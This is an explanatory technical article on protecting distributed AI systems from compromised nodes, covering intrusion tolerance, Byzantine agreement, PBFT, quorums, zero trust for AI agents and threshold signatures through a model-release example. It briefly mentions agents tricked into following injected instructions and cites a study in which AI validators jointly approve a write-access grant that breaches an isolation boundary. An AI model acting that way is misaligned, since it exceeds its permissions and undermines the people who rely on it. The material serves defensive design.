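# Structural and perimeter security for distributed AI systems: how to keep one compromised node from corrupting results or authorising decisions

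## Defending a boundary and designing for compromised nodes

A distributed AI system spreads its work over several machines, processes or software agents that exchange messages across a network. Each of these is a node, as is any person or device holding a cryptographic key the system depends on. Operators can protect the system in two ways. Perimeter security keeps attackers outside a boundary and treats whatever is inside it as trusted. Structural security uses replication and cryptography to arrange the nodes so that an attacker who takes over a stated number of them still cannot alter a result or authorise an action. Most research on structural security is called intrusion tolerance, an idea that dates from the 1980s.

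A compromised node is one that an attacker controls. The attacker may have broken into it, owned it from the start, or tricked a software agent into following instructions it should have ignored. The node may then send anything to anyone, including different messages to different nodes. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault.

Four security properties matter here. Integrity means that nobody alters data, computations or decisions without authority. Confidentiality means that only permitted readers learn a piece of information, and availability means that the system responds when its users need it. Authorisation grants a particular identity permission to perform a particular action. It requires authentication, which establishes who made the request. Structural security mainly serves integrity and authorisation. It can weaken confidentiality, because if a secret is copied to four machines,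 an attacker can steal it from any of them.

The problem arises in three kinds of AI system. In distributed training, many workers each compute changes to a model from their own share of the data and a coordinator combines them, so one worker that submits false changes can damage the model everyone receives. In remote inference, a user sends a question to a machine that someone else runs, but cannot see how it produces the answer. The newest kind is a group of agents, which are language models equipped with tools. They propose actions, review each other's proposals and carry them out, so one agent under an attacker's influence may approve an action that nobody wanted.

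### An example: releasing a new model

A company might answer users' requests from several hundred inference servers, all running the same language model. Each time its engineers produce a new version, the company needs a way to decide whether the servers may load it.

Suppose first that a single release server, behind a firewall on the company's internal network, decides which model versions to release. When an engineer submits a new version, the server checks that the file came from the training team and passed the safety tests, as the release policy requires. If so, the server signs the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The inference servers load any file whose hash carries that signature.

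Now an attacker obtains one administrator's credential, perhaps a password typed into a fake login page or a key left in a log. The attacker logs in, switches off the checks and has the server sign the hash of an altered model. The login was valid, the request came from inside the network and the signature is genuine, so the inference servers have no basis for rejecting the file, and the whole fleet loads it.

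Under structural security, the company gives the decision to four nodes, each with its own signing key and administrator. Each node checks the proposed version independently. The inference servers load a file only if at least three of the four nodes have signed its hash. Three nodes form a quorum, a set large enough for its agreement to count as the system's decision. The same stolen credential now gives the attacker control of one node. That node can sign the altered model, withhold its signature from good ones, or send contradictory messages to the others. It cannot produce the other two signatures needed to release the altered model, and the other three nodes can still release a good version without it. The attacker can still read whatever the node could read.

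The example assumes that no single administrator's password opens all four machines. If one did, stealing it would again be enough to compromise the whole system. The example also assumes that the three sound nodes can detect an altered model, since a node's signature provides no protection if the node signs everything it receives.

### The perimeter and the machines behind it

Organisations had good reasons for building perimeters. When most of their machines stood in their own buildings and reached the outside world through a few connections, a firewall on each connection covered everything behind it, and staff had only a few places to configure and watch. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write that federal agencies enforced largely static policies at large choke points because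 of the limits of the technology and to get the most effect for their effort. Rose and colleagues still credit perimeter firewalls with blocking attackers from the internet.

Perimeter security is weak against an attacker who has already got through. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then share the boarding area with crew and staff, all trusted to the same degree. The boarding area corresponds to everything behind the firewall. An attacker who enters at one machine can move on to others, which security engineers call lateral movement. Rose and colleagues count this among the biggest challenges that federal agencies have faced.

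An attacker therefore doesn't need an administrator's credential to begin an attack on the release server. They might first compromise the machine that displays meeting-room bookings. If the release server accepts connections from any internal address, the attacker can probe it from that machine for unpatched flaws and reused passwords. One compromised node can thus harm everything it can reach, and then everything those machines can reach.

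Many distributed AI systems also have no boundary that encloses all their machines. A company may rent its training workers from a cloud provider, or send its users' questions to machines that belong to strangers, and its own firewall cannot surround those machines. Rose and colleagues make the same observation about ordinary enterprises with remote staff and cloud services, which no longer have a single, easily identified perimeter.

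### Intrusion tolerance

*Intrusion-Resilient Middleware Design and Validation*, by Verissimo, Correia and colleagues, starts from the premise that systems are too complex to be free of vulnerabilities, so some attacks will succeed. It explains how a security failure happens in terms of attacks, vulnerabilities and intrusions. A vulnerability is a fault in the system that someone could exploit, such as a coding error or a weak password. An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit a vulnerability. If the attack succeeds, the result is an intrusion, which can lead to a security failure if nothing contains it. In the release example, the false login page is the attack, the reusable password is the vulnerability, and the attacker's session on the server is the intrusion. The failure occurs when the fleet loads the altered model.

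Defenders can interrupt this sequence at several points. An intrusion requires both an attack and a vulnerability it can exploit, so blocking either one prevents it. Firewalls filter out attacks, while patches and careful configuration remove vulnerabilities. Verissimo and colleagues group all such measures under intrusion prevention. Intrusion tolerance acts later, to keep an intrusion from causing a failure. Defenders can detect the intruder, recover from the damage, or mask the intrusion, for example by having several components vote when the attacker controls only a minority of them.

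Masking's advantage over detection is that nobody needs to notice the intruder. The inference servers count signatures the same way whether the attacker holds one release node or none. But a masked intrusion is still present and counts against the fault budget, the largest number of compromised nodes that a design claims to tolerate, usually written as f. Verissimo and colleagues give n = 3f + 1 as the typical minimum number of nodes, so a budget of one calls for four. They also warn that faults wear a system down until too few sound nodes remain, so a long-lived system needs repair as well as voting.

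Some of the same researchers worked out the underlying concepts in a European project called MAFTIA. *Intrusion-Tolerant Middleware* (Veríssimo, Neves and colleagues, 2004) separates the goals of a security policy from its rules. For example, "The fleet loads only approved models" is a goal, and "Only its administrator logs in to a release node" is a rule that serves it. The attacker's login breaks the rule, which warns that the goal is in danger while the system can still act to protect it. The MAFTIA researchers argue that nobody could achieve intrusion tolerance if every detectable anomaly made the whole system insecure. They add that the distinction repeats at each level. Losing a release node is a complete security failure for that node but only one fault for the group of four to tolerate.

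Both works also distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trust means accepted dependence, so component A trusts component B if B's misbehaviour could make A go wrong. Trustworthiness is the degree to which B has the properties A depends on. The inference fleet trusts the single release server completely because it loads whatever the server signs, even if nobody has patched that server for five years. The company could make the server more trustworthy by hardening it, or it could change what the fleet depends on. With four nodes, the fleet depends on the attacker controlling no more than one of them. Some dependence always remains, here on the code that verifies the signatures and on the list of valid keys, and many designs deliberately include a small trusted component.

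None of these researchers offers tolerance as a substitute for prevention. Verissimo and colleagues write that it extends the reach of classical security, and the MAFTIA report calls it an additional defence. Some arithmetic shows how much the two need each other. Let p be the probability that an attacker takes over any given node within a year, and assume that each takeover is independent of the rest. A single release server falls with probability p. The four-node design loses its guarantee once two or more nodes fall, and the probability of that is

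1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³.

At p = 1% the result is about 0.06%, and at 10% it is about 5%. At 30% it is about 35%, which is higher than the single server's risk; the two risks are equal near 23%. Four neglected machines can thus be riskier than one well-kept machine. Two compromised nodes would still be one signature short of releasing a bad model, but they could block every good one, and a design that tolerates only one compromised node guarantees nothing in that case. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that nodes are compromised independently. Verissimo and colleagues identify this assumption as the point where methods for accidental faults fail, because an attacker can look for one flaw that all the nodes share. The smaller figures are therefore best cases.

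### Zero trust

Zero trust is the best-known successor to the perimeter. Like structural security, it assumes that the attacker is already inside, so the two are easy to confuse. Rose and colleagues describe zero trust as a set of principles for deciding each access request separately, and granting only the privileges the task needs, on a network that the defender regards as compromised. A policy engine grants or refuses access based on the requester's identity, the state of the device and other circumstances. A policy administrator then signals an enforcement point in front of the resource to open or close the connection. Access to one resource does not automatically give access to another.

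This deals well with the meeting-room machine. Its account has no permission to use the release server, so the enforcement point refuses the request even though it comes from an internal address. It may not stop an attacker who uses the administrator's valid credential on the administrator's own laptop. Rose and colleagues acknowledge this gap, giving the example that someone with a human resources employee's credentials and company device may still be able to open the employee database. Narrower permissions help, but someone has to maintain the release server, and whoever controls that person's account controls the server's signature.

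The MAFTIA report by Veríssimo and colleagues distinguishes theft of privilege, an unauthorised increase in an attacker's access rights, from abuse of privilege, the improper use of operations the attacker's existing rights allow. Zero trust makes theft harder and limits how far abuse can spread. But if one identity can approve a release alone, an attacker who controls that identity can approve one too.

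Zero trust also introduces components that are attractive targets. Rose and colleagues note that a compromised policy administrator could allow access to resources that the policy would otherwise block, and they recommend careful configuration, monitoring, and an audit trail of changes. They also suggest replicating policy enforcement in several locations to protect against denial-of-service attacks. Replication helps availability but can weaken integrity, because if each copy can grant access by itself, an attacker may pick whichever copy is easiest to break.

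In 2026 NIST began to extend these principles to AI agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Their draft concept paper for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, includes agents in automated deployment pipelines as a possible use case, which is close to the release example. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), gives deploying code to production as an example of what agents may do. According to *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop opinion piece by a security vendor's chief executive, in September the centre outlined a demonstration of agent identity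 in a setting that combines software development, security and operations. The centre is still gathering comments on the work.

In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe two bad habits. People hand their own passwords to agents, and developers give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identity, short-lived and narrowly scoped credentials, and protocols that tie a token to its rightful sender. These measures would make the first step of the release attack harder, but they would not change the number of nodes that must agree to a release.

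A human approver may be a weak substitute for the missing second node. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents which ask too often train people to click "allow" by reflex, and a reflex approval gives the attacker little to overcome. Officials disagree about how much human involvement is practical. At a Washington event in October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026), an adviser at Customs and Border Protection said that a human must always be in the loop, while a security lead at the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies had the resources to keep a person involved at every step. Felipe Fernandez of the security firm Fortinet Federal proposed dividing a workflow among several agents and giving each only the privileges for its own task. This limits what any one agent can access, but the agent responsible for approval still approves alone.

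### Layers, copies and a test

Defence in depth puts several successive barriers in an attacker's way. The company might protect its release server with a firewall, a second login factor and monitoring software, each of which lowers p in the calculation above. But an attacker who gets past them all still reaches a single machine whose signature is enough. The barriers may also share a weakness. For example, an administrator's laptop with a live session can let an attacker bypass all of them at once.

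Decentralisation spreads a system over several machines, sites or owners, but it doesn't determine how many of them must agree. Suppose the company puts its four release nodes in four countries and lets any one of them approve a version for the whole fleet, so that a regional outage never delays a release. An attacker then needs to compromise only the weakest node. With p at 1%, the chance that at least one node is compromised within the year is about 3.9%, nearly four times the risk of the single server. Under the three-signature rule, the figure for the same machines was 0.06%. The difference is due entirely to the approval rule that the inference servers apply before they load a file.

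Each of these designs can be tested by asking what an attacker could change or approve by controlling one node. Because the attacker can choose the node, the worst case determines whether the design passes. A design that claims a budget of two compromised nodes must pass for every pair. The table applies this test to the release example.

| What the attacker owns | One server behind a firewall | One server under zero trust | Four nodes, three signatures |
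|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated internal machine | Can reach the release server and attack it | Cannot connect to the release server | Approves nothing, and must go on to take several nodes |
| One release administrator's laptop and login | Approves any version | Approves any version | Supplies one of the three signatures |
| The policy administrator | Does not exist in this design | Can open the release server to the attacker | Can open all four nodes to the attacker, if it guards them all |
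| One inference server | Can give its own users answers from any model | The same | The same |

The policy administrator's row shows that a four-node design can easily acquire a fifth node that matters more than the others. Inference servers pose a separate problem because the signatures only determine which file an uncompromised server loads. A compromised server can run a different model and return its answers as normal. To detect this, users would need a way to check the computation itself.

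## How replicas reach one result when one of them lies

The release nodes in the running example judge each file separately, and three signatures are enough to approve it. The company may also want the whole fleet to run the same version. Suppose two engineers submit versions A and B in the same minute and both pass every test. The four nodes must all choose the same one as release 17, even if a compromised node sends A to some of them and B to others. Engineers call such copies of one service replicas, and the theory of how replicas agree when some send false messages dates from around 1980.

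### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents the problem as a story. Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. The second condition rules out the trivial procedure in which everyone always retreats. Loyal generals stand for honest nodes, which follow the protocol, and traitors stand for compromised nodes.

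Three generals cannot meet both conditions if one of them may be a traitor and nobody signs messages. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander. He asks Lieutenant 2, who answers that the commander told him to retreat. Two different situations would produce exactly these messages:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both lieutenants to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it.
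- The commander is a traitor who sent the two lieutenants different orders, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which situation he is in, so he must act the same way in both. He has to attack when the commander is loyal, so he must attack here too. Lieutenant 2 can reason the same way about his own order, so he also always obeys the commander. When the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this often lead to errors, and they refer readers to a rigorous proof they published in 1980.

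A fourth general makes the problem solvable. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two. Each then follows the majority of the three values he holds, or retreats if there is no majority. If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor, the other two each hold the true order twice and follow it. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and accurately relay what they received, so they hold the same three values and reach the same decision.

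Tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues derive this from the three-general case, where a single traitor makes the problem unsolvable. If six generals could tolerate two traitors, three generals could tolerate one by each playing the part of two of the six, because the traitor would control only two parts. Since three generals can't tolerate a traitor, six can't tolerate two. More than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if the loyal ones only need to agree approximately, such as by attacking within ten minutes of one another.

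The procedure requires many more messages as the number of traitors grows, because the lieutenants must relay reports of reports. Four generals exchange nine messages to tolerate one traitor, while seven generals exchange 156 to tolerate two.

### Signatures and timing

Unforgeable signatures prevent a traitor from misreporting someone else's order, so Lieutenant 2 cannot invent a "retreat" that the commander never signed. Lamport and colleagues show that three generals can then tolerate one traitor, and that larger groups can tolerate any number. A treacherous commander might still sign both "attack" and "retreat", but when the lieutenants exchange the signed orders, each holds both, which proves that he is a traitor. They then apply the same fixed rule and retreat.

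This solution depends on timing. A lieutenant who has seen only one signed order must know when he can stop waiting for another, so Lamport and colleagues assume that every message sent arrives and that a receiver can detect when none was sent. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, distinguishes three timing conditions. A synchronous system has known upper limits on how long messages take and how far processor speeds can differ. An asynchronous system has no such limits. Partial synchrony lies in between, and in one version the limits exist but nobody knows them in advance.

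If a defence relies on a time limit, an attacker can try to defeat it by slowing honest nodes. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, observe that delaying an honest node is generally easier than taking control of it. They describe an attack on two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, which expelled any replica that appeared faulty. The attacker takes over one replica, has it behave correctly, and slows honest replicas until the group expels them. With each expulsion, the compromised replica makes up a larger share of the group.

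Without a time limit on message delivery, signatures cannot stop one compromised node in a group of three from making the other two accept different results. Suppose the attacker controls node 1, which leads the group. Node 1 signs "A" for node 2 and "B" for node 3, while the attacker delays all messages between nodes 2 and 3. Node 2 has two signatures on A, including its own. It cannot wait for node 3 indefinitely, because node 3 might be the compromised one and never answer. For the group to make progress, node 2 must eventually accept A, and by the same reasoning node 3 must accept B. When the delayed messages arrive, the contradictory signatures expose node 1, but the two honest nodes have already acted on different results.

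*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, a longer account by Castro and Liskov from 2002, gives the general argument. Let n be the number of nodes and f the number of compromised nodes the service must tolerate. To keep working, the service has to answer after hearing from n − f nodes, since the other f may be compromised and silent. Suppose it stores a value at one set of n − f nodes and later reads it from another. The two sets may have only n − 2f nodes in common. The silent nodes may also have been honest but slow, in which case f of the shared nodes could be compromised. That leaves only n − 3f honest nodes that are certain to be in both sets. The read is reliable only if there is at least one, so n must be greater than 3f, whether or not the nodes sign their messages.

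Distributed-systems researchers divide a system's guarantees into safety, meaning that it never does the wrong thing, and liveness, meaning that it eventually does something. For the release service, safety means that no two honest nodes ever accept different versions as release 17, and liveness means that some version eventually becomes release 17. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee both agreement and progress in an asynchronous system if even one node may fail. Designers usually respond by guaranteeing safety under any delay, and liveness only if messages eventually arrive in reasonable time. DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), a research conference's award notice, credits Dwork and colleagues with contributing to this understanding. With this design, an attacker who floods the network can delay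 a release but cannot make honest nodes accept different versions of it.

### Overlapping quorums

Voting protocols achieve safety by making their quorums overlap. If each quorum contains q of the n nodes, any two quorums must share at least 2q − n nodes. The standard design has n = 3f + 1 nodes and quorums of q = 2f + 1, so the overlap is at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1.

At most f of the shared nodes are compromised, so at least one honest node belongs to both quorums. An honest node votes for only one version per release number, so two versions cannot both collect a quorum of votes for release 17.

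The quorum must also be small enough for the honest nodes to form one alone. All f compromised nodes may refuse to vote, so q cannot exceed n − f. Safety requires any two quorums to share at least f + 1 nodes, so 2q − n ≥ f + 1. Substituting the largest permitted q gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1. Lamport and colleagues found the same bound for unsigned messages.

To tolerate one compromised node, the company needs four nodes and quorums of three. Tolerating two takes seven nodes and quorums of five. Adding a fifth node would not let the system tolerate a second compromised node, and it could do harm if the quorum stayed at three. Two groups of three among five nodes may share only one node, and if that node is compromised, it can vote for both versions. The quorum would have to rise to four. Castro and Liskov note that replicas beyond 3f + 1, where f is the number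 of faulty replicas tolerated, slow their system down without making it more resilient.

### State machine replication

Quorums settle a single choice, but a service handles a long series of requests, each of which may depend on earlier ones. The general method for replicating such a service is state machine replication, which Schneider explained in the 1990 tutorial *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*. A state machine consists of stored data and a set of commands that change the data or produce output. Its outputs depend only on the sequence of requests it has processed. The release service could store the current version's number and hash, with one command that makes a new file current.

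Honest replicas produce the same results if they start with the same data and process the same requests in the same order. Schneider splits this into two requirements, agreement (every honest replica receives every request) and order (they all process the requests in the same sequence).

Some services don't need the ordering requirement. Schneider notes that replicas can process two requests in either order if the outputs and final state are the same. Adding A and B to a list of approved files meets this condition, which is why the simple three-signature rule could work without an ordering protocol. Order does matter when the requests make A or B the current version, because the later request replaces the earlier one.

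State machine replication also requires determinism, so that the same request applied to the same data always gives the same result. Ordinary software can violate this in small ways. Suppose the policy requires each file to wait 24 hours before release. If a request arrives just as the wait ends, one replica's clock may show that 24 hours have passed while another's shows a second remaining. The honest replicas then disagree although neither has malfunctioned. A safety test that randomly samples the model's answers can cause the same problem, since a borderline file may pass on one node and fail on another.

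Castro and Liskov offer two remedies for cases like the clock. The leader can choose the uncertain value and attach it to the request, so that all replicas use the same one. The replicas must be able to check the value, because a compromised leader could send them all the same wrong time. Alternatively, the leader can collect values from 2f + 1 replicas, and each replica computes the result from that set, for example by taking the median. Schneider points out that with at most f false values among 2f + 1, the median always lies within the range of the honest ones. Random safety tests need more care, because a compromised leader could pick easy questions if the choice were left to it.

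Schneider's tutorial gives 2f + 1 as the number of replicas needed to tolerate f Byzantine faults. This many are needed to outvote wrong outputs once the honest replicas have processed the same requests in the same order. Getting the honest replicas to agree on the requests and their order without relying on time limits takes 3f + 1 replicas, though designs that place a small trusted device in each node can do this with 2f + 1.

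Something must also count the votes. Schneider explains that a single vote counter would defeat the purpose, because its failure alone could produce a wrong result. He gives the job to the client, the program that asked for the result. An attacker who controls the counting program then already controls the client and gains nothing more by miscounting. In the release example, each inference server counts the votes for itself.

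### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Castro and Liskov's 1999 protocol, usually called PBFT, orders the requests. They presented it as the first state machine replication protocol to work correctly in asynchronous networks despite Byzantine faults. Most later protocols of this kind descend from it, according to *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog commentary with the same title as their paper.

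One replica acts as leader and the others as backups. The period under one leader is a view, and leadership passes from replica to replica in a fixed sequence. A request goes through five steps:

1. **Request.** The client sends the leader a signed request, such as "make A the current version".
2. **Proposal.** The leader assigns the next free number, here 17, and sends the backups a message containing the number, the view and the request's hash. A backup accepts the proposal only if the signatures are valid, the view is current, and it has not already accepted a different request as number 17 in that view.
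3. **First voting round.** Each backup that accepts the proposal sends a matching vote to every other replica. Once a replica holds the proposal and 2f matching votes from backups, it has a certificate, a collection of messages showing that a quorum approved this request as number 17.
4. **Second voting round.** Each replica that holds a certificate announces this to all the others. When a replica has 2f + 1 such announcements, which may include its own, it treats the request as final. It executes the request after executing all those with lower numbers.
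5. **Reply.** Each replica sends its result directly to the client.

The second round protects decisions when the leader changes. Suppose the protocol had only one round. Node 2 collects a certificate for A and switches to it immediately, but the network delays its messages to the other nodes, which give up waiting and appoint a new leader. The new leader consults nodes 1, 3 and 4. None of them reports a certificate for A, so the new leader assigns number 17 to B, although node 2 is already running A. With the second round, node 2 cannot act until three nodes have announced certificates, and at least two of those nodes are honest. Any three nodes that a new leader consults include at least one of those two.

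Backups replace a leader when requests stop progressing. Each backup starts a timer when it receives a valid request. If the timer runs out before the request is executed, the backup stops taking part in the current view and asks to move to the next one, attaching every certificate it holds for requests since the last confirmed checkpoint. The new leader needs such messages from a quorum, including its own. It must propose each certified request again under its old number and fill any gaps with null requests that do nothing. The backups repeat this calculation and reject any plan that omits a certified request.

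A compromised backup cannot remove a good leader by complaining, because a change takes at least f + 1 complaints. Because leaders rotate in a fixed order, no more than f in a row can be compromised. Each time a new leader fails to make progress, the replicas double the time they wait before trying the next one. This gives slow but honest leaders a chance to finish.

The client accepts a result once f + 1 different replicas have sent matching replies. At most f replicas are compromised, so at least one of those replies comes from an honest replica. Honest replicas reply only after the quorum has finalised its decision. With four nodes, an inference server that asks for the current version therefore needs two matching replies.

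The earlier rule requires three signatures on a file because each signature is a vote, and two votes for A would leave the other two nodes free to vote for B. A PBFT reply comes after the voting, when no competing version can win, so the client only needs enough replies to be sure that at least one is truthful.

### A leader that proposes two versions

Suppose the attacker controls node 1 while it is the leader. Node 1 proposes version A as release 17 to nodes 2 and 3, but proposes version B under the same number to node 4. Nodes 2 and 3 vote for A, node 4 votes for B, and node 1 can vote for both. In the second case in the table, the attacker also controls node 2. Node 1 sends A to node 3 and B to node 4, and nodes 1 and 2 each vote for both versions.

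| Attacker controls | Version | Nodes that support it | Total | Reaches the quorum of three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Node 1 | B | 1, 4 | 2 | No |
| Nodes 1 and 2 | A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Nodes 1 and 2 | B | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | Yes |

With one compromised node, only A can win. The attacker can still choose whether to cooperate in the second round. If node 1 cooperates, nodes 2 and 3 reach the required three announcements and switch to A, and node 4 catches up later by copying the confirmed state from the others. If node 1 stays silent, A has only two announcements, and the release stalls until the timers run out and node 2 takes over as leader. Nodes 2 and 3 both present their certificates for A, so A must keep number 17, and nodes 2, 3 and 4 complete the release without node 1. The attacker has delayed the release, and the engineer who submitted B must wait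 for release 18.

Node 1 could also propose a different version to each backup. No version would then get more than two votes, and the backups would replace Node 1 as leader. So the attacker can influence which valid request goes first and how long it takes, but cannot make two honest nodes accept different versions.

With two compromised nodes, both versions can obtain certificates, because the two quorums share only nodes 1 and 2, which the attacker controls. Node 3 switches to A and node 4 to B, though each has followed the protocol and holds a valid certificate for its choice. If nodes 1 and 2 then send one set of replies to half the fleet and another set to the rest, the fleet splits between the two versions.

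The attacker can bypass the voting. Inference servers accept any two matching replies, so nodes 1 and 2 can send replies that name an altered model, C, which the honest nodes have never seen. If the servers also apply the original rule and require three signatures on the file itself, C will have only two of them, provided nodes 3 and 4 refuse to sign it. The company therefore has reason to keep the signature check even after it adopts an ordering protocol.

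### The protocol's assumptions

As the example shows, the most important assumption is that the attacker controls no more than f nodes. Past that number, the protocol loses its guarantees all at once, and the replicas may not notice that anything is wrong. Castro and Liskov remark that replication helps little when replicas tend to fail together, for instance because they all run the same faulty software.

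In the 1999 design, nodes count toward the limit for as long as they remain compromised, so a patient attacker could exceed it by taking one node this year and another the next. In their 2002 article, Castro and Liskov add regular recovery for every replica, whether or not anyone suspects it. Their system can tolerate any number of compromises over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the replicas are compromised within one recovery window. They report that the window can be as short as a few minutes under normal conditions. However, recovery depends on further assumptions, so some of the trust shifts to those.

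PBFT also depends on authenticated messages. Each replica must be able to tell which node sent a message, or a single compromised node could vote for all the others. The membership must also be fixed and known, because if anyone could add replicas, an attacker could create enough of them to form a quorum. PBFT changes the leader but never the set of replicas, and all replicas hold each other's keys. Whoever maintains the list of release nodes therefore has more power than any single node on it.

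Honest replicas must start with the same data and compute the same answer from the same request. Otherwise, four nodes that are all working as designed may send the client four different replies, leaving it with no result to accept. Safety requires no assumption about message delays, but liveness requires that they don't keep growing indefinitely.

### Agreement and permission

PBFT ensures that honest replicas process the same request, even if that request is harmful. If an attacker steals an engineer's credential and submits a harmful model, four honest replicas can all agree that this model is release 17. Castro and Liskov note that in their replicated file system, a faulty client can write garbage to a shared file and every honest replica will store it.

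Each replica must therefore check whether a request is permitted before carrying it out. Castro and Liskov's system authenticates clients and refuses operations they have no right to perform. They also recommend designing operations that preserve the service's own rules, so that even a client with access cannot break those rules. For example, the release service might offer a command to release a file that has passed its tests, but none to set the current version directly.

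Schneider gives a simple example of such a check in a service that grants one client at a time exclusive use of a resource. In his first version, any client can send the command that releases the resource. A faulty client could therefore release it while another client was still using it, and the service would then admit a second user. His corrected version ignores the command unless it comes from the client that holds the resource. Because every replica makes the same deterministic test, they all ignore the same commands.

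For the release service, the equivalent checks are those in the release policy, and each replica should make them itself. If all four replicas rely on one test server's report, the attacker needs to take over only that server. Lamport and colleagues describe the same limitation for sensors. Their procedure can make all processors use the same reading, but that reading may be meaningless if the sensor is broken, so an important measurement needs several sensors.

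The check is harder when no simple program can decide whether an action is acceptable. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) describe AI validators reviewing a request to give a read-only deployment account write access in a production system. All the validators follow the voting protocol, but a quorum approves the change even though it breaches an isolation boundary the system was supposed to maintain. He and Yu distinguish protocol agreement from semantic validity, which is whether the approved action satisfies the policy. They point out that classical replication assumes every honest replica applies the same correct rules. That assumption is reasonable when replicas compare a file's hash with a list, but much less so when the voters are language models.

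### Costs in machines, messages and delay

Tolerating Byzantine faults takes more machines than tolerating crashes. Schneider calculates that f + 1 replicas are enough to survive f failures if a failed machine always stops in a way the others can detect, so surviving one such failure takes two machines. PBFT needs four machines to tolerate one compromised node and seven to tolerate two. In the release example, each machine must also run its own checks. If the safety tests take several hours on expensive hardware, running them four times will probably cost far more than the voting.

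The number of messages grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, because in both voting rounds the replicas send votes to one another. If we count each recipient separately and every node takes part, one request takes

1 + (n − 1) + (n − 1)² + n(n − 1) + n = 2n² − n + 1

messages, where the terms stand for the request, the proposal, the two voting rounds and the replies. Four nodes exchange 29 messages and seven exchange 92. With 13 nodes, enough for a budget of four, the total is 326. This is manageable for a small committee that approves releases, but it would be a poor way to coordinate several hundred inference servers. They can remain clients and ask the committee for its decision.

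The basic protocol takes five message delays from request to reply. Castro and Liskov reduce this to four by letting replicas execute a request provisionally after the first voting round. The client must then wait for 2f + 1 matching replies instead of f + 1. Read-only requests can take a single round trip, but the client again needs 2f + 1 matching replies.

In their 1999 experiments, Castro and Liskov ran four replicas on identical workstations. An operation that did nothing took 3.35 milliseconds, compared with 0.82 milliseconds on an unreplicated server. They regard this as the worst case, because any real work would make the overhead a smaller share of the total time. They then built a replicated file system and ran a benchmark that imitates software development by copying, reading and compiling files. It took 64.5 seconds, 26% longer than the 51.1 seconds the same file system took without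 replication.

Castro and Liskov's headline figure was a 3% slowdown relative to the workstations' standard network file system, which took 62.5 seconds. That comparison somewhat favours replication, because the standard system had to write certain changes to disk before answering, while the replicated one protected them by keeping copies on several machines. The 26% figure is therefore the better estimate of how much the protocol itself slowed the system. The 2002 article reports results between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary file systems, using four and seven replicas.

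These measurements are more than two decades old, and modern processors and networks would give different times. The 1999 runs also had no faults, and the software did not yet include leader replacement, so the results do not show how the service would perform while a compromised leader was stalling it. Users would then wait at least until the backups' timers ran out, which could take much longer than an ordinary request.

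Much of PBFT's speed came from avoiding digital signatures, which took 43 milliseconds each to create on a processor of the time. A message authentication code, a short tag computed with a secret key that two nodes share, took about 10 microseconds. Castro and Liskov used these codes for everything except the rare messages for changing leaders. But only someone who holds the shared key can check such a code, and that person could also have created it. An auditor therefore cannot use the codes to establish later which nodes approved release 17, and needs signatures that anyone can verify.

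## Requiring several keys for an action, and making records tamper-evident

Once the release nodes have agreed on a version, the inference servers need proof of the decision, and auditors may need the same proof a year later. Signatures provide this proof. If an action requires several keys and each holder has only one, the signatures also show that no holder acted alone.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for protecting computers. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. If different people, programs or organisations hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

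Many organisations adopt this principle only as an office rule. A company's handbook may require two managers to approve each model before an administrator installs it. Saltzer and Schroeder call such a rule a prescript. It discourages abuse by making people stop and consider whether an action is needed. But anyone with the administrator's password can still install any file without approval. The company could write a deployment program that waits for both approvals, but an attacker who controls that program can skip the wait. To close this gap, the company can configure the inference servers to reject any model that lacks a cryptographic signature which no single person or machine can produce.

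### Splitting a secret

The three-signature rule in the release example gives each node its own key, but a single key can also be divided among the nodes. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Shamir showed how to divide a secret into n pieces, now usually called shares, so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it. He began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, while Shamir's method gives each scientist one number.

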